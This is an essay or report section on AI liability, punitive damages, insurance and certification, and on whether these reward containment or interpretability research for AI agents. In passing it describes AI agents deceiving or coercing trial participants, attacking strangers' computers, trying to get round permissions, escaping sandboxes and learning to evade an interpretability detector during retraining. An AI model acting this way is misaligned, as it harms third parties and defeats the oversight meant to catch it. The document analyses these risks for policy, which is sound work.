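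Texas tested a remedy in 2001, when it began requiring drillers to carry insurance or a similar guarantee for damage beyond their own assets. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms then did much less environmental damage and produced less, and that most of their production moved to larger firms with better records. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations of water protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers but hardly changed among large ones, and that the small drillers with the worst records left the industry. The weak response among large drillers is good evidence that limited assets had been the problem, but these results don't show how much of the improvement came from better precautions and how much from the worst firms leaving.

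### Damages for near misses

A guarantee works only for harms that someone could pay for. Nobody can collect damages after human extinction, and no insurer would cover a million deaths. Weil would therefore make firms pay for the risk of such a catastrophe in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) describes a hypothetical agent running a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it can't recruit enough patients honestly, it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some fall ill. They can sue, and their case shows that the firm released an agent willing to deceive people to finish a task. If releasing it also carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the firm would owe a millionth of the value of everything extinction would destroy. At $10 million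 a life, and counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, that is $80 billion.

The court would divide this sum among the victims of related smaller harms. Let N be the expected harm from catastrophes for which nobody could collect damages, C_T the ordinary harm that the firm could expect its agent to cause, and C_P the loss of one particular victim. That victim's punitive damages are

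S = N × (C_P/C_T) × (E_P/E_A).

Suppose the agent in the worked example also carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, so N is $10 million. The break-in has a 10% chance of causing $50 million in harm, so C_T is $5 million. If the break-in happens, the victim receives $50 million in compensation and $100 million in punitive damages (10 × 50/5). Before the release, the firm expects to pay 10% of $150 million, or $15 million, which equals the total expected harm.

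Weil suggests at one point that a jury could use the harm the agent actually did as C_T. Here that would be $50 million, and the punitive award would shrink to $10 million. The firm would then expect to pay only $1 million for a $10 million risk, because nine times out of ten there would be no break-in and no lawsuit.

The last part of the formula expresses Weil's main condition, that precautions against the smaller harm should also reduce the risk of catastrophe. E_P is 1 if precautions that halve the victim's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if those precautions cut the catastrophic risk by only a tenth. E_A is the average of these scores across all ordinary harms. If half of the agent's ordinary harm came from break-ins scored at 1 and half from billing mistakes scored at 0.2, the average would be 0.6. For every dollar they lost, break-in victims would receive $3.33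 in punitive damages and victims of billing mistakes would receive 67 cents.

American courts could not award these sums today. They require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, the Constitution limits how far such damages may exceed compensation, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Weil thinks legislation is more likely to allow them. Juries would also need an estimate of N. Weil suggests testing whether a model is capable of causing particular catastrophes and how likely it would be to cause them, with opposing experts arguing over the results. Errors in jury estimates would be acceptable as long as they were not systematically too high or too low.

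In a commentary for LawAI, Weil calls the estimate a formidable challenge but says every policy for reducing AI risk depends on one. That is true, but most policies can work with a rougher estimate. A regulator can ban a release whether the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, but Weil's formula would make the damages ten times higher in the first case.

The estimate would give firms reasons both for and against studying their agents. A firm that could show that its agent was unlikely to cause a catastrophe would owe less after a near miss. In the AXRP interview, Weil hopes that a firm unsure about its agent would wait six months for better interpretability tools. But the jury would judge the risk by what the firm knew or should have known at the time, so a worrying test result could raise N and the damages.

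### Removing the warnings without removing the danger

A reader commenting on Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) worried that its liability scheme would deter only small incidents. Weil concedes that liability could give AI companies strong incentives to eliminate these small incidents, which serve as warnings, "without doing very much to mitigate the catastrophic risk". Weil also accepts that the scheme would work poorly if company leaders expected few warnings before a catastrophe, which is one reason to add compulsory insurance.

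The formula contains a partial defence. Suppose the firm halves the chance of a break-in to 5% and leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged. C_T falls to $2.5 million, so the punitive award after a break-in doubles to $200 million, and the firm still expects to pay $10 million for the catastrophic risk. Reducing ordinary harm doesn't lower that amount unless the firm eliminates such harm completely, in which case nobody sues and the firm pays nothing.

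The defence fails earlier than that, because the awards outgrow the firm's assets. If the firm cut the chance of a break-in to 1%, the punitive award would have to be $1 billion. A firm with $500 million would then expect to lose only $5 million, although the expected harm was $10.5 million. A firm that could pay for the accident may therefore be unable to pay a judgment that includes near-miss damages. Similarly, Dari Mattiacci and de Geest find that punitive damages in general can correct a judgment-proof firm's incentives only if its assets at least equal the average harm. When the firm controls the size of the harm, punitive damages can also make it stop trying to stay solvent.

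A firm could take either of two hypothetical precautions with this agent. Tighter containment costs $4 million, cuts the chance of a break-in from 10% to 0.1%, and removes a tenth of the catastrophic risk. Research to find out why the agent attacks other computers costs $6 million and removes 70% of both risks. Including the remaining expected harm, containment costs society about $13 million and research $10.5 million. A firm rich enough to pay any award would choose the research. But after containment, a rare break-in would bring an award of about $9 billion, and a firm with less than $6.5 billion would find containment cheaper because it could not pay the full award.

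Weil would give heavy weight to the link between the two risks, so that a victim receives punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the risk of the large one. This weakens the reward for cosmetic fixes. But if every small incident has a cheap fix that leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged, no victim receives punitive damages, and the firm pays nothing for that risk.

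Containment is more likely than understanding to prevent small incidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe as much. A sandbox stops agents that are too clumsy to escape, and those are the ones that cause small, visible incidents. An agent able to cause a catastrophe may also be able to get out. Patching the particular hole that an agent used has the same weakness. The public product's instructions and software may have it too. OpenAI found in its test that they could make attacks far rarer, but nobody has shown that they would reduce the chance of something far worse by nearly as much.

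Containment that limits what any agent can reach, by contrast, reduces small and large harms together. An agent with no route to a power grid can't damage it, however skilled it is or whatever it wants. Understanding why an agent attacks other computers should also reduce both, if they have the same cause and the firm removes it. But if the firm instead keeps retraining the agent until an interpretability detector stops raising alarms, it might only teach the agent to avoid the pattern the detector looks for. The firm would then lose its warnings, just as it would by building a better sandbox.

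## What insurers can check, and what they therefore reward

When an insurer pays a firm's damages, the firm gains from preventing harm only if prevention lowers its premium. The insurer can lower the premium only for precautions it can check. If it can check a sandbox but not an interpretability test, insurance will favour containment even where strict liability alone would not.

People have less motive to prevent a loss that someone else will pay for, a problem economists call moral hazard. It matters because insurers often pay nearly all of a loss. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research that found only thirteen cases in 25 years in which companies' outside directors paid damages out of their own pockets. But policies usually come up for renewal every year, so a firm with a poor record can expect its premium to rise.

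### When the premium replaces the damages

Shavell's *On Liability and Insurance* (1982) shows that insurers' response to moral hazard depends on whether they can observe how careful a firm is. If they can, they tie the premium to the firm's care. The firm then buys full cover and still takes the right precautions, because it pays for the expected harm through the premium. If they can't, they sell only partial cover, so the firm bears part of each loss and has some reason to prevent it.

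In the worked example, a risk-neutral firm able to pay $50 million would not need insurance, and the 70% inspection would still be worth $2.22 million to it. Suppose the firm is more cautious and buys full cover at a fair premium, equal to the damages the insurer expects to pay. The premium would be $5 million for an agent that nobody has inspected or contained, and zero for a contained agent, because it does no harm.

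Suppose also that the insurer can confirm that an agent is in a sandbox but can't tell whether the firm inspected the agent. If the insurer offered a discount for inspected agents, every firm would claim it, so the insurer charges $5 million for any uncontained agent. After a clear result, the firm can pay that premium or contain the agent for $4 million. It contains the agent, as it would have done without the inspection, so the inspection is worth nothing to the firm.

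If the insurer can verify the inspection, it knows that a cleared agent has a 3.2% chance of being hazardous and charges about $1.61 million to insure it. The firm pays this premium for each of the 93% of agents that pass and $4 million to contain each of the others. Its average cost per agent falls from $4 million to $1.78 million, so the inspection is again worth its full $2.22 million.

The failure to verify does more damage if containment costs $6 million. The firm then releases every agent and pays the $5 million premium. If it inspects an agent privately and the alarm goes off, containment would cost $1 million more than the premium it saves. A firm that cared only about money would release an agent it knew to be hazardous and leave the insurer with a $50 million claim. Insurers protect themselves by refusing to pay for harm that the customer expected, and by cancelling policies when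 a customer hides important facts. These terms discourage a firm from ignoring an alarm, but they don't discourage it from skipping inspection, because it then has no alarm to ignore or hide.

Partial cover can partly replace verification. Suppose the inspection costs $1 million and the insurer knows how well it works but not which firms have used it. If the insurer charges the price for a cleared agent and makes the firm pay the first $20 million of any damages, the premium is $0.97 million. A firm that skipped the inspection and released its agent would expect to pay $2.97 million in all, while one that inspected would expect to pay $2.78 million, including the inspection. The firm therefore inspects even if no one checks. If it had to pay only the first $10 million, it would skip the inspection, because skipping would cost $2.29 million, less than inspecting. This approach works only for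 a firm that can afford to lose $20 million, and it leaves the firm with some of the risk it bought insurance to avoid.

### When a bad result costs more than ignorance

Even an inspection that the insurer can verify may leave a firm worse off. A firm that doesn't know whether its case is safe or dangerous pays a premium that averages the two. If it finds out, it may pay much less or much more. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this gamble classification risk.

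They show that under strict liability, information always has positive value to a cautious firm without insurance, because an uninsured firm already bears the whole gamble. Fair insurance lets the ignorant firm avoid the gamble, so information can have negative value. Let A be the average saving in care and harm from being informed, and let ψ be the most that the firm would pay to avoid the gamble over its future costs. The firm prefers ignorance, even if the information is free, when

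A < ψ.

This can't happen in the original example, because the firm spends $4 million on containment if it stays ignorant, and an inspected agent never costs more than that. But suppose the only way to contain the agent is to withdraw a successful product, at a cost of $40 million. A firm that stays ignorant releases the agent and pays a $5 million premium. With a verified inspection, it has a 93% chance of paying $1.61 million and a 7% chance of losing $40 million. The inspection lowers its average cost by $0.7 million, but a firm with $60 million in assets could sensibly turn it down.

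In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, such a refusal is also right for society, because victims receive full compensation either way and the firm's aversion to the gamble counts as a real loss.

Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe a policy that can remove this problem. Every firm pays the same premium, and the insurer reimburses the extra cost of care for firms that discover a danger and deal with it. In the $40 million case, the premium would be $4.3 million, with $1.5 million for expected harm and $2.8 million for expected withdrawals. That is less than the $5 million the firm would pay if it stayed ignorant, and discovering a danger would no longer leave it worse off. The insurer would have to verify the danger, though, because a firm whose product was failing commercially would welcome $40 million for withdrawing it.

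### Insurance for agents in late 2026

For years, ordinary business policies covered AI losses because nothing in them excluded those losses. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that this "silent AI" coverage is now ending. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced an optional exclusion for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines to include systems that write code. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and policies that cover professional mistakes, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

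Some British insurers now cover AI explicitly, while American insurers focus on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. In September the British firm CFC added AI to its intellectual property policy, following its rival Beazley (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market with no clear standard.

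Cyber insurance is a poor fit for break-ins by AI agents, though it is the most natural type of cover for them. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) points out that most cyber policies cover losses from a specific security event, such as an attack on a server. If a company gives an agent network access to repair weaknesses, and the agent exploits one and exposes private data, there may be no conventional hacker and no initial unauthorised access. In August, most cyber insurers were clarifying their wording rather than excluding AI. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell more specialised cover for failures such as invented facts and poor performance.

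An exclusion can encourage understanding more than badly priced cover does. The basic model applies to a firm that knows it must pay for its agent's harm and has the money to do so, and in that model the 70% inspection is worth $2.22 million. But Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), thinks many companies have lost AI cover without realising it. Such a firm takes the same risks as an insured one, and there may be nobody able to pay its victims.

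Insurers have few past claims to help them price coverage for agents. Sasha Romanosky, a RAND researcher quoted by Claims Journal, thinks the industry is still discovering how agents work and which security controls would contain them. Insurers also worry that one model could cause losses at many customers at once. A flaw inside a widely used model could do this, whereas a careless permission setting usually harms one customer. Understanding models would therefore help insurers most with this risk, but some insurers are discussing excluding it from coverage.

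Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in October, wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer that runs the containment controls itself doesn't have to rely on the customer's description of them. It could in principle run an interpretability monitor too, but it would need access to the model's internal activity, which a customer using a closed model can't provide.

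### Counting a certification standard's requirements

AI insurers seldom publish how they set premiums, so certification standards are the best public guide to what they check. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) created AIUC-1, a standard for agents. Its founders had the background to look inside models. One was an early Anthropic employee and another had been chief operating officer of METR (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026 Lovable became the first coding-agent platform with the certificate, which comes with insurance from the Lloyd's market (Stan, 2026, *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*).

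AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, includes the whole standard, which has 51 active requirements. The table groups them by what an auditor would have to look at.

| Subject | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies, plans and records | 16 | A plan for responding to a security breach |
| Safeguards on inputs and outputs | 14 | Preventing leaks of personal data |
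| Limits on access and actions | 7 | Restricting an agent to approved tools |
| Tests of behaviour | 7 | Quarterly outside tests of how an agent uses its tools |
| Monitoring, logging and human intervention | 6 | Logs of what the agent did |
| Model internals | 1 | A collection of documents that includes interpretability reports |

Some requirements could go in a different row, but only one mentions interpretability, and that one is optional and also covers more general documents about a model. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists the standard's 49 requirements as of January. By July, AIUC had added two more, on leaked passwords and the security of code that agents write. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the British standards body assesses governance, policies, processes and operational controls for its part of the audit.

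The standard gives some kinds of containment more weight than others. Limiting an agent to approved services is one of the standard's main controls, while running the agent's code in a sandbox is only a supplementary one. A firm can also meet many of the requirements with paperwork, the kind of spending the online commentator expected a negligence rule to encourage.

AIUC reasonably argues for looking at deployed systems, because a test of the underlying model can't show whether a customer has given its agent far too much access. AIUC also advises financial firms to rely on records of what an agent did, not on its written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached a decision. But an audit of permissions can't show whether an agent will try to get round them, as OpenAI's agents did. AIUC does ask firms to investigate the developers whose models they use, but mainly about data handling,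 security and legal compliance.

The emphasis on testing behaviour may also reflect which tests work. In AuditBench, the best prompting tool found planted flaws far more often than the interpretability tools. An insurer that refused discounts for interpretability in 2026 might be judging the evidence correctly. A bias against interpretability would arise later if a reliable interpretability method appeared and insurers still could not tell whether a customer had used it properly.

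### Fuel tanks and ransomware

The best evidence that insurers can reduce risk comes from petrol stations, whose underground tanks can leak into drinking water. Haitao Yin, Alexander Pfaff and Howard Kunreuther argued in 2011 that insurance could succeed where fines and safety rules had failed. Small owners escape fines by going bankrupt, and regulators can't inspect every station. An insurer can charge more for a leak-prone tank before it leaks.

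Yin, Kunreuther and Matthew White measured the effect in a separate paper that year. Many American states ran public funds that paid for cleanups without charging riskier owners more. When one state ended its fund and owners had to buy private insurance, leaks fell by more than 20%. They estimated that the change prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved more than $400 million. Owners had closed or replaced their worst tanks because insurers charged more to cover them.

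This comparison is between two kinds of insurance, so it shows the benefit of risk-based premiums rather than of insurance itself. The risk is also unusually easy to price. An insurer can check a tank's age and construction, and can tell from thousands of past leaks how much they matter, without having to know why a particular tank will fail.

Cyber insurers have done less well. In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), Romanosky and colleagues studied policies that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Some insurers charged a flat rate, others based the price on a company's size and industry, and only the more sophisticated formulas included its security. In 2017, Daniel Woods and colleagues compared 24 application forms from British and American insurers with two leading lists of recommended security controls, and found that the forms did not match good practice.

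Ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, exposed the weakness. According to the ratings agency Fitch, American insurers' claims and related costs on stand-alone cyber policies averaged 42% of premiums from 2015 to 2019, then jumped to 73% in 2020. Insurers raised prices and began insisting on precautions such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

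Insurers may not have chosen the most useful precaution. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' questionnaires with their later claims. Companies that locked down their systems' settings were nearly six times less likely to suffer a successful attack. Those with multi-factor authentication were only 1.4 times less likely, possibly because many had not applied it everywhere. These are correlations, and careful companies probably differ in other ways. But they suggest that an insurer can reward a precaution that is easy to ask about and learn only years later that another works better.

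Kenneally told Hinton that standard cyber controls had not helped in 92% of AI incidents. Her company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so she benefits if they believe this. Even if the figure is right, it is evidence against the controls insurers now check and doesn't show that interpretability would have done better.

### The nuclear precedent

Insurers of rare catastrophes can't wait for claims to learn which precautions work. Trout (2024) proposes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that AI law copy the American rules for nuclear power, which date from 1957. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, and nobody else would be liable for those events. The law would cap the developers' liability and require them to carry insurance.

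A cap may not encourage carelessness because, as Trout points out, a firm's assets already limit what it can pay. If the cap is higher than those assets and the firm must insure up to it, the firm faces more of the harm than it would without the scheme. Trout expects that raising the cap above roughly $200 billion would reduce how much developers do without making them more careful. The developers that most underestimate the danger are likely to be among the most successful, and compulsory insurance makes them pay in advance, according to someone else's estimate of the risk.

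Nuclear insurers have few accidents to count, so they model how one could happen. They also send specialised engineers to inspect plants and share their recommendations with the owners. The industry also has its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took the unusual step of passing them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

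An insurer that prices catastrophes from a model of their causes needs to know why an AI agent might cause one, so it would gain from research on that question. This is the strongest reason to think that insurance could favour understanding. But nuclear insurers could draw on established physics and engineering, and a reactor changes little over decades. Developers release new AI models every few months, and an insurer would have to revise its estimate each time.

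The nuclear precedent also differs from Trout's proposal in who must carry the insurance. A nuclear plant's operator carries it, and it pays even if the reactor's designer was at fault. Trout would instead require insurance of the developer, whose role is closer to the designer's. This is better for interpretability, because the developer can let its insurer examine the model.

### Whether insurers would pay for shared research

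Trout doesn't think spillovers to competitors would stop insurers from funding research into AI catastrophes. No single insurer could cover such losses, so insurers would have to pool their money, as American nuclear insurers do, and the pool would have no competitors.

Whether a pool would fund interpretability depends on who pays for containment. In the worked example, when containment costs $4 million, the five firms contain every agent and the pool pays no claims. The 70% inspection would save each firm an average of $3.72 million on containment but cost the pool $1.5 million in new claims. A pool that could charge only for expected claims would therefore gain nothing from developing the inspection. A monopoly insurer free to set prices could charge almost $4 million to insure a cleared agent and collect nearly all of the $11.1 million saving, so the research would be worth its $3 million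 cost.

Trout suggests preventing monopoly prices by regulating premiums or by encouraging firms to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Regulated premiums would remove the motive to do the research unless the regulator let the pool charge for it. A mutual would keep the motive, because the firms that own it are the ones that save on containment. Compulsory membership would make all of them share the cost of the research.

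The pool has a more direct interest in the inspection when containment costs $6 million, because the firms then release all five agents without containment and the pool expects to pay $25 million in claims. The inspection would reduce that to $7.5 million. Even if the pool paid to contain the agents that failed, it would save $15.4 million until it next set premiums. Insurers are therefore most likely to fund understanding of agents that firms would otherwise release without containment.

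Insurers have paid for shared research before. American fire insurers supported Underwriters Laboratories from its beginnings in the 1890s, when it tested electrical equipment, and car insurers have funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety since 1959. The nuclear industry is a less encouraging example, because the utilities themselves set up and fund its main shared research institute. The fire and car insurers mostly paid for standard tests for comparing products. Insurers of AI agents might begin by paying to measure how many dangerous agents an inspection misses and how many safe ones it flags. Even an insurer that could verify an inspection would need both numbers to decide what discount to give.

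## What current laws and bills would reward

Some AI liability laws and bills make a firm pay whenever its agent does harm. Others make it pay only when the agent was defective or the firm was careless, and one protects the firm from lawsuits if it publishes enough about its model. The table compares them.

| Law or bill | Who pays | Does fault matter? | Where the firm's knowledge enters | Spending that saves the firm money |
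|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive (covers products marketed after 9 December 2026) | Manufacturer, including an AI developer | No, but the product must be defective | Duty to disclose evidence, rebuttable presumptions, defence for undiscoverable defects | Preventing defects, and being able to explain the system |
| CLAIM Act (House discussion draft, October 2026) | Developer | No | Mostly in proving which agent did the harm | Whatever prevents harm most cheaply |
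| AI LEAD Act (Senate bill, 2025) | Developer, and sometimes the deployer | Yes for design, less for other claims | What a reasonable developer would have designed or warned about | Safer designs and better warnings |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Senate proposal, October 2026) | Developer and operator | Yes | Whether the developer knew or should have known that the agent could hack | Safeguards, and removing hacking skills |
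| New Jersey chatbot bill | Chatbot provider | Not in name, but possibly in practice | Depends on the test for a defect | Safer designs |
| RISE Act (Senate bill, 2025) | Mostly the professional who uses the AI | The developer pays for recklessness or wilful misconduct | Published documents about the model | Documentation |
| Existing American law (the White House's preference) | Unsettled | Usually | Proof of carelessness or intent | Precautions that a jury will recognise |

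None of the American bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any federal bill it has not passed by then will lapse, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### The European rule for defective software

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, which was disputed under the 1985 directive it replaces, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Each member state must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there can't sue a private company under the new directive, but judges must interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as they can.

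The manufacturer is liable without proof of carelessness, but only if the product is defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. An agent that attacks a stranger's computers unprompted would presumably count as defective.

Hugging Face still could not have used the directive. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes, and it doesn't cover the theft of credentials. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the makers of high-risk AI to disclose evidence, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a proven fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.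 If an agent breaks into a European company's systems, the company must therefore rely on national law, which in most countries means proving fault.

The directive would apply to an agent that runs the heating in people's homes. A victim with a plausible case can ask the court to make the developer disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets, and it can require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form. The court presumes that the product was defective if the developer refuses to disclose the evidence, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

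Even if a developer discloses everything, the court must presume a defect, or a causal link between the defect and the harm, when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. The directive's preamble gives the example of a victim who would have to "explain the inner workings of an AI system".

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, which gives it a reason to understand its agent. The basic model left this reason out because it assumed that courts make no mistakes about causation. Suppose there is a 4% chance that fires with some other cause will do $50 million of damage in homes where the agent is running, and that a court will presume the agent started them. The developer then expects to pay $2 million for harm its agent did not cause. If it could prove the real cause three times out of four, it would save $1.5 million on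 average.

The developer can also prove this without interpretability. Logs may show that the agent never sent a command to the boiler, and the case would be even simpler if the developer had denied the agent access to the boiler. An explanation of the agent's internal computations helps more when the parties dispute whether the agent has a dangerous tendency at all. But the judge would have to trust that explanation, and researchers can't yet check many of the explanations they produce. The developer must also disclose the tests that went badly.

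### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer can escape liability under the directive by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the company knew, so a firm gains nothing by ignoring published research. In a 1997 case about the old directive, an adviser to the European Court of Justice said that a study by a researcher in Manchuria, published only in Chinese in a local journal, might not count as accessible to a European company.

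In the worked example, suppose no inspection exists yet, and courts accept that a hazardous agent's flaw was undiscoverable. The firm releases every agent and owes nothing, while victims bear $5 million of expected harm per agent. Then a university laboratory publishes the inspection that catches 70% of hazardous agents. Courts now treat those hazards as discoverable, so a firm that skips the inspection expects to pay $3.5 million per agent. A firm that uses it spends an average of $0.28 million on containing agents that set off an alarm, and owes nothing for the hazards the inspection misses.

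Once the inspection exists, a firm would therefore pay up to $3.22 million to use it. Society gains the same amount from its use, compared with releasing every agent unexamined. But the firm was better off before the laboratory published, because the firm paid nothing then. The defence therefore gives firms a strong reason to use other people's research, but also a reason not to do their own.

A court could instead judge the product by what people have learned by the time of the trial. The legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar compared these two approaches in *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (1998). If hindsight always revealed the flaw in the example, the firm would owe the full $50 million for every hazardous agent it released. It would contain every agent for $4 million until it had an inspection. The 70% inspection would be worth $2.22 million to the firm, as under pure strict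 liability. That would give the firm a reason to fund the research, although rivals could still copy the result.

Member states have some power to remove the defence. Finland and Luxembourg did so under the 1985 directive. The new directive lets member states keep such exceptions and add others for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies them.

Judges may also read the defence narrowly. In 2001 an English court applied the old directive to patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. When some of them were infected, no test could identify which bags of blood carried the virus. The judge still rejected the defence, because doctors had known that some bags did. AI developers are in a similar position. They have known since at least July 2026 that agents sometimes attack strangers' computers, even if no test can identify which agents will. If EU courts reason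 as the English judge did, developers could not use the defence when comparable behaviour injures people or damages their homes. They would have to pay for harm from hazards they could not detect, so they would gain from learning to detect them.

When courts assess scientific knowledge, they can also count discoveries made after a product is sold, for as long as the manufacturer keeps control of it. The developer of a closed model therefore has to keep up with research for as long as it offers the model. This applies less to open-weight models, which largely leave their developer's control on release.

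### American bills that would let victims sue

The CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) is the American proposal closest to pure strict liability. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, released it as a discussion draft on 7 October. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue the developers of agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

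A developer under this rule would have the same incentives as in the basic model. Strict liability would also not remove some of the developer's reasons to avoid understanding its agents. For example, rivals could copy its research, and its records could help victims trace an attack.

A strict liability statute would probably not keep a developer's other internal records out of court. The model strict liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) adds a new claim and leaves negligence and product liability claims available. A victim who brought both kinds of claim could still demand records of what the developer knew. The bill would also void contracts that require others to reimburse a frontier developer, such as OpenAI's 2025 terms for business customers.

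The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, is much closer to negligence. Under the text before the U.S. Congress, a victim can win by proving that the developer failed to "exercise reasonable care" in designing the system. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that such a claim can rest on a reasonable alternative design. The bill also covers inadequate warnings and broken promises, and The National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists strict liability as a further claim. The strict liability claim covers products that are defective or unreasonably dangerous, so a court might still weigh the agent's risks against its benefits.

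The design claim favours precautions that already exist. A lawyer can easily describe a sandbox to a jury and name other companies that use one. It is harder to argue that a developer should have worked out why its agent misbehaves if nobody has shown how to do so. Published interpretability research could change this by giving victims a better design to cite, and a developer that ignored it would then look careless.

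The bill does less to encourage precautions by deployers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a deployer is liable in its own right only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. Otherwise, the court must dismiss the deployer if the developer is a party to the case and solvent. A business that carelessly gave an agent access to far too many accounts has arguably done neither, so it would have little reason to narrow the agent's permissions, even if that were the cheapest precaution.

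If the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the deployer owes whatever the developer would have owed. An American company that runs a foreign open-weight model could therefore be liable for flaws that somebody else built in. Because it has the model's weights, it could inspect the model as well as contain it, and it would benefit from doing either. A deployer that rented a closed model from a small start-up would face the same liability but couldn't inspect the model, so its best protection would be to choose a better-funded developer.

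The bill would also apply to lawsuits filed after its enactment over harm that occurred before enactment. This could compensate earlier victims but can't change the precautions that firms have already chosen. Another clause would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability for harm from AI. A deployer could use that clause to challenge a developer's cap on damages.

A New Jersey bill would impose strict liability on chatbot providers, according to The National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. Its effect would depend on what counts as a defect. The state's product liability statute generally protects a manufacturer if no practical and feasible safer design existed when it sold the product. If courts applied the same test to chatbots, a provider would owe nothing for a flaw that nobody knew how to fix, and research into fixing it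 would increase what providers owed.

Product liability bills can also steer firms by listing what makes a product defective. Under a second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), courts would consider an AI model's human control mechanisms, among other factors. A developer could satisfy that factor with a stop button and an approval step, both of which are forms of containment.

### Making hacking by agents a crime

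Hawley has also proposed a narrower bill with Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as introduced, but Hawley's press release of 1 October says only that the senators "announced" it.

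*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, covers the bill's conditions for liability. An operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, would face civil and criminal liability for knowingly running one that recklessly causes damage by hacking. A developer would face both if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Murphy said that executives could go to prison.

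The condition for holding the developer liable concerns what the agent can do. A developer gains little by not testing for hacking skills, because it can still be liable if it "should have known" about them. Removing those skills would take the agent outside the rule. If the skills stay, the developer must rely on its safeguards. Research into why the agent attacks other computers would help the developer in court only if jurors accepted it as a safeguard.

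Criminal penalties would push further towards containment than damages do. In the basic model, a firm would contain an agent that had passed the 70% inspection only if damages for a $50 million harm exceeded $124 million. An executive who risked prison might insist on containing every agent, including those that passed. In the example, this would cost society $1.22 million more per agent than relying on a $1 million inspection.

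### Immunity in return for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis took the opposite approach in the RISE Act, which she proposed in June 2025. The bill would give developers immunity from civil lawsuits over errors their AI makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. The professional would remain responsible for the advice. NBC News reports that the bill would not protect developers that act recklessly or commit wilful misconduct. It also would not cover self-driving vehicles or, normally, an AI agent's break-in at a stranger's company.

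To qualify, the developer must publish a specification of how it wants the model to behave and a model card describing how it trained and tested the model. It must also tell professionals about known failures and update the documents within 30 days of discovering a new failure.

This rewards a developer for sharing what it already knows. Professionals can use the information to decide when to trust the model, and rival developers can learn from it, which eases the problem of research that nobody funds because everyone can copy it. But the immunity doesn't depend on how hard the developer looked for failures. A developer that finds a new failure must publish it or risk losing its protection, and it can avoid that duty by not looking.

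Congress could instead grant immunity only to developers that had run the best available tests and acted on the results. This would closely resemble a negligence rule that excuses any firm whose inspection found no problem. Under such a rule, the inspection would be worth more to the firm than to society, and the firm would prefer a test that rarely flagged a problem.

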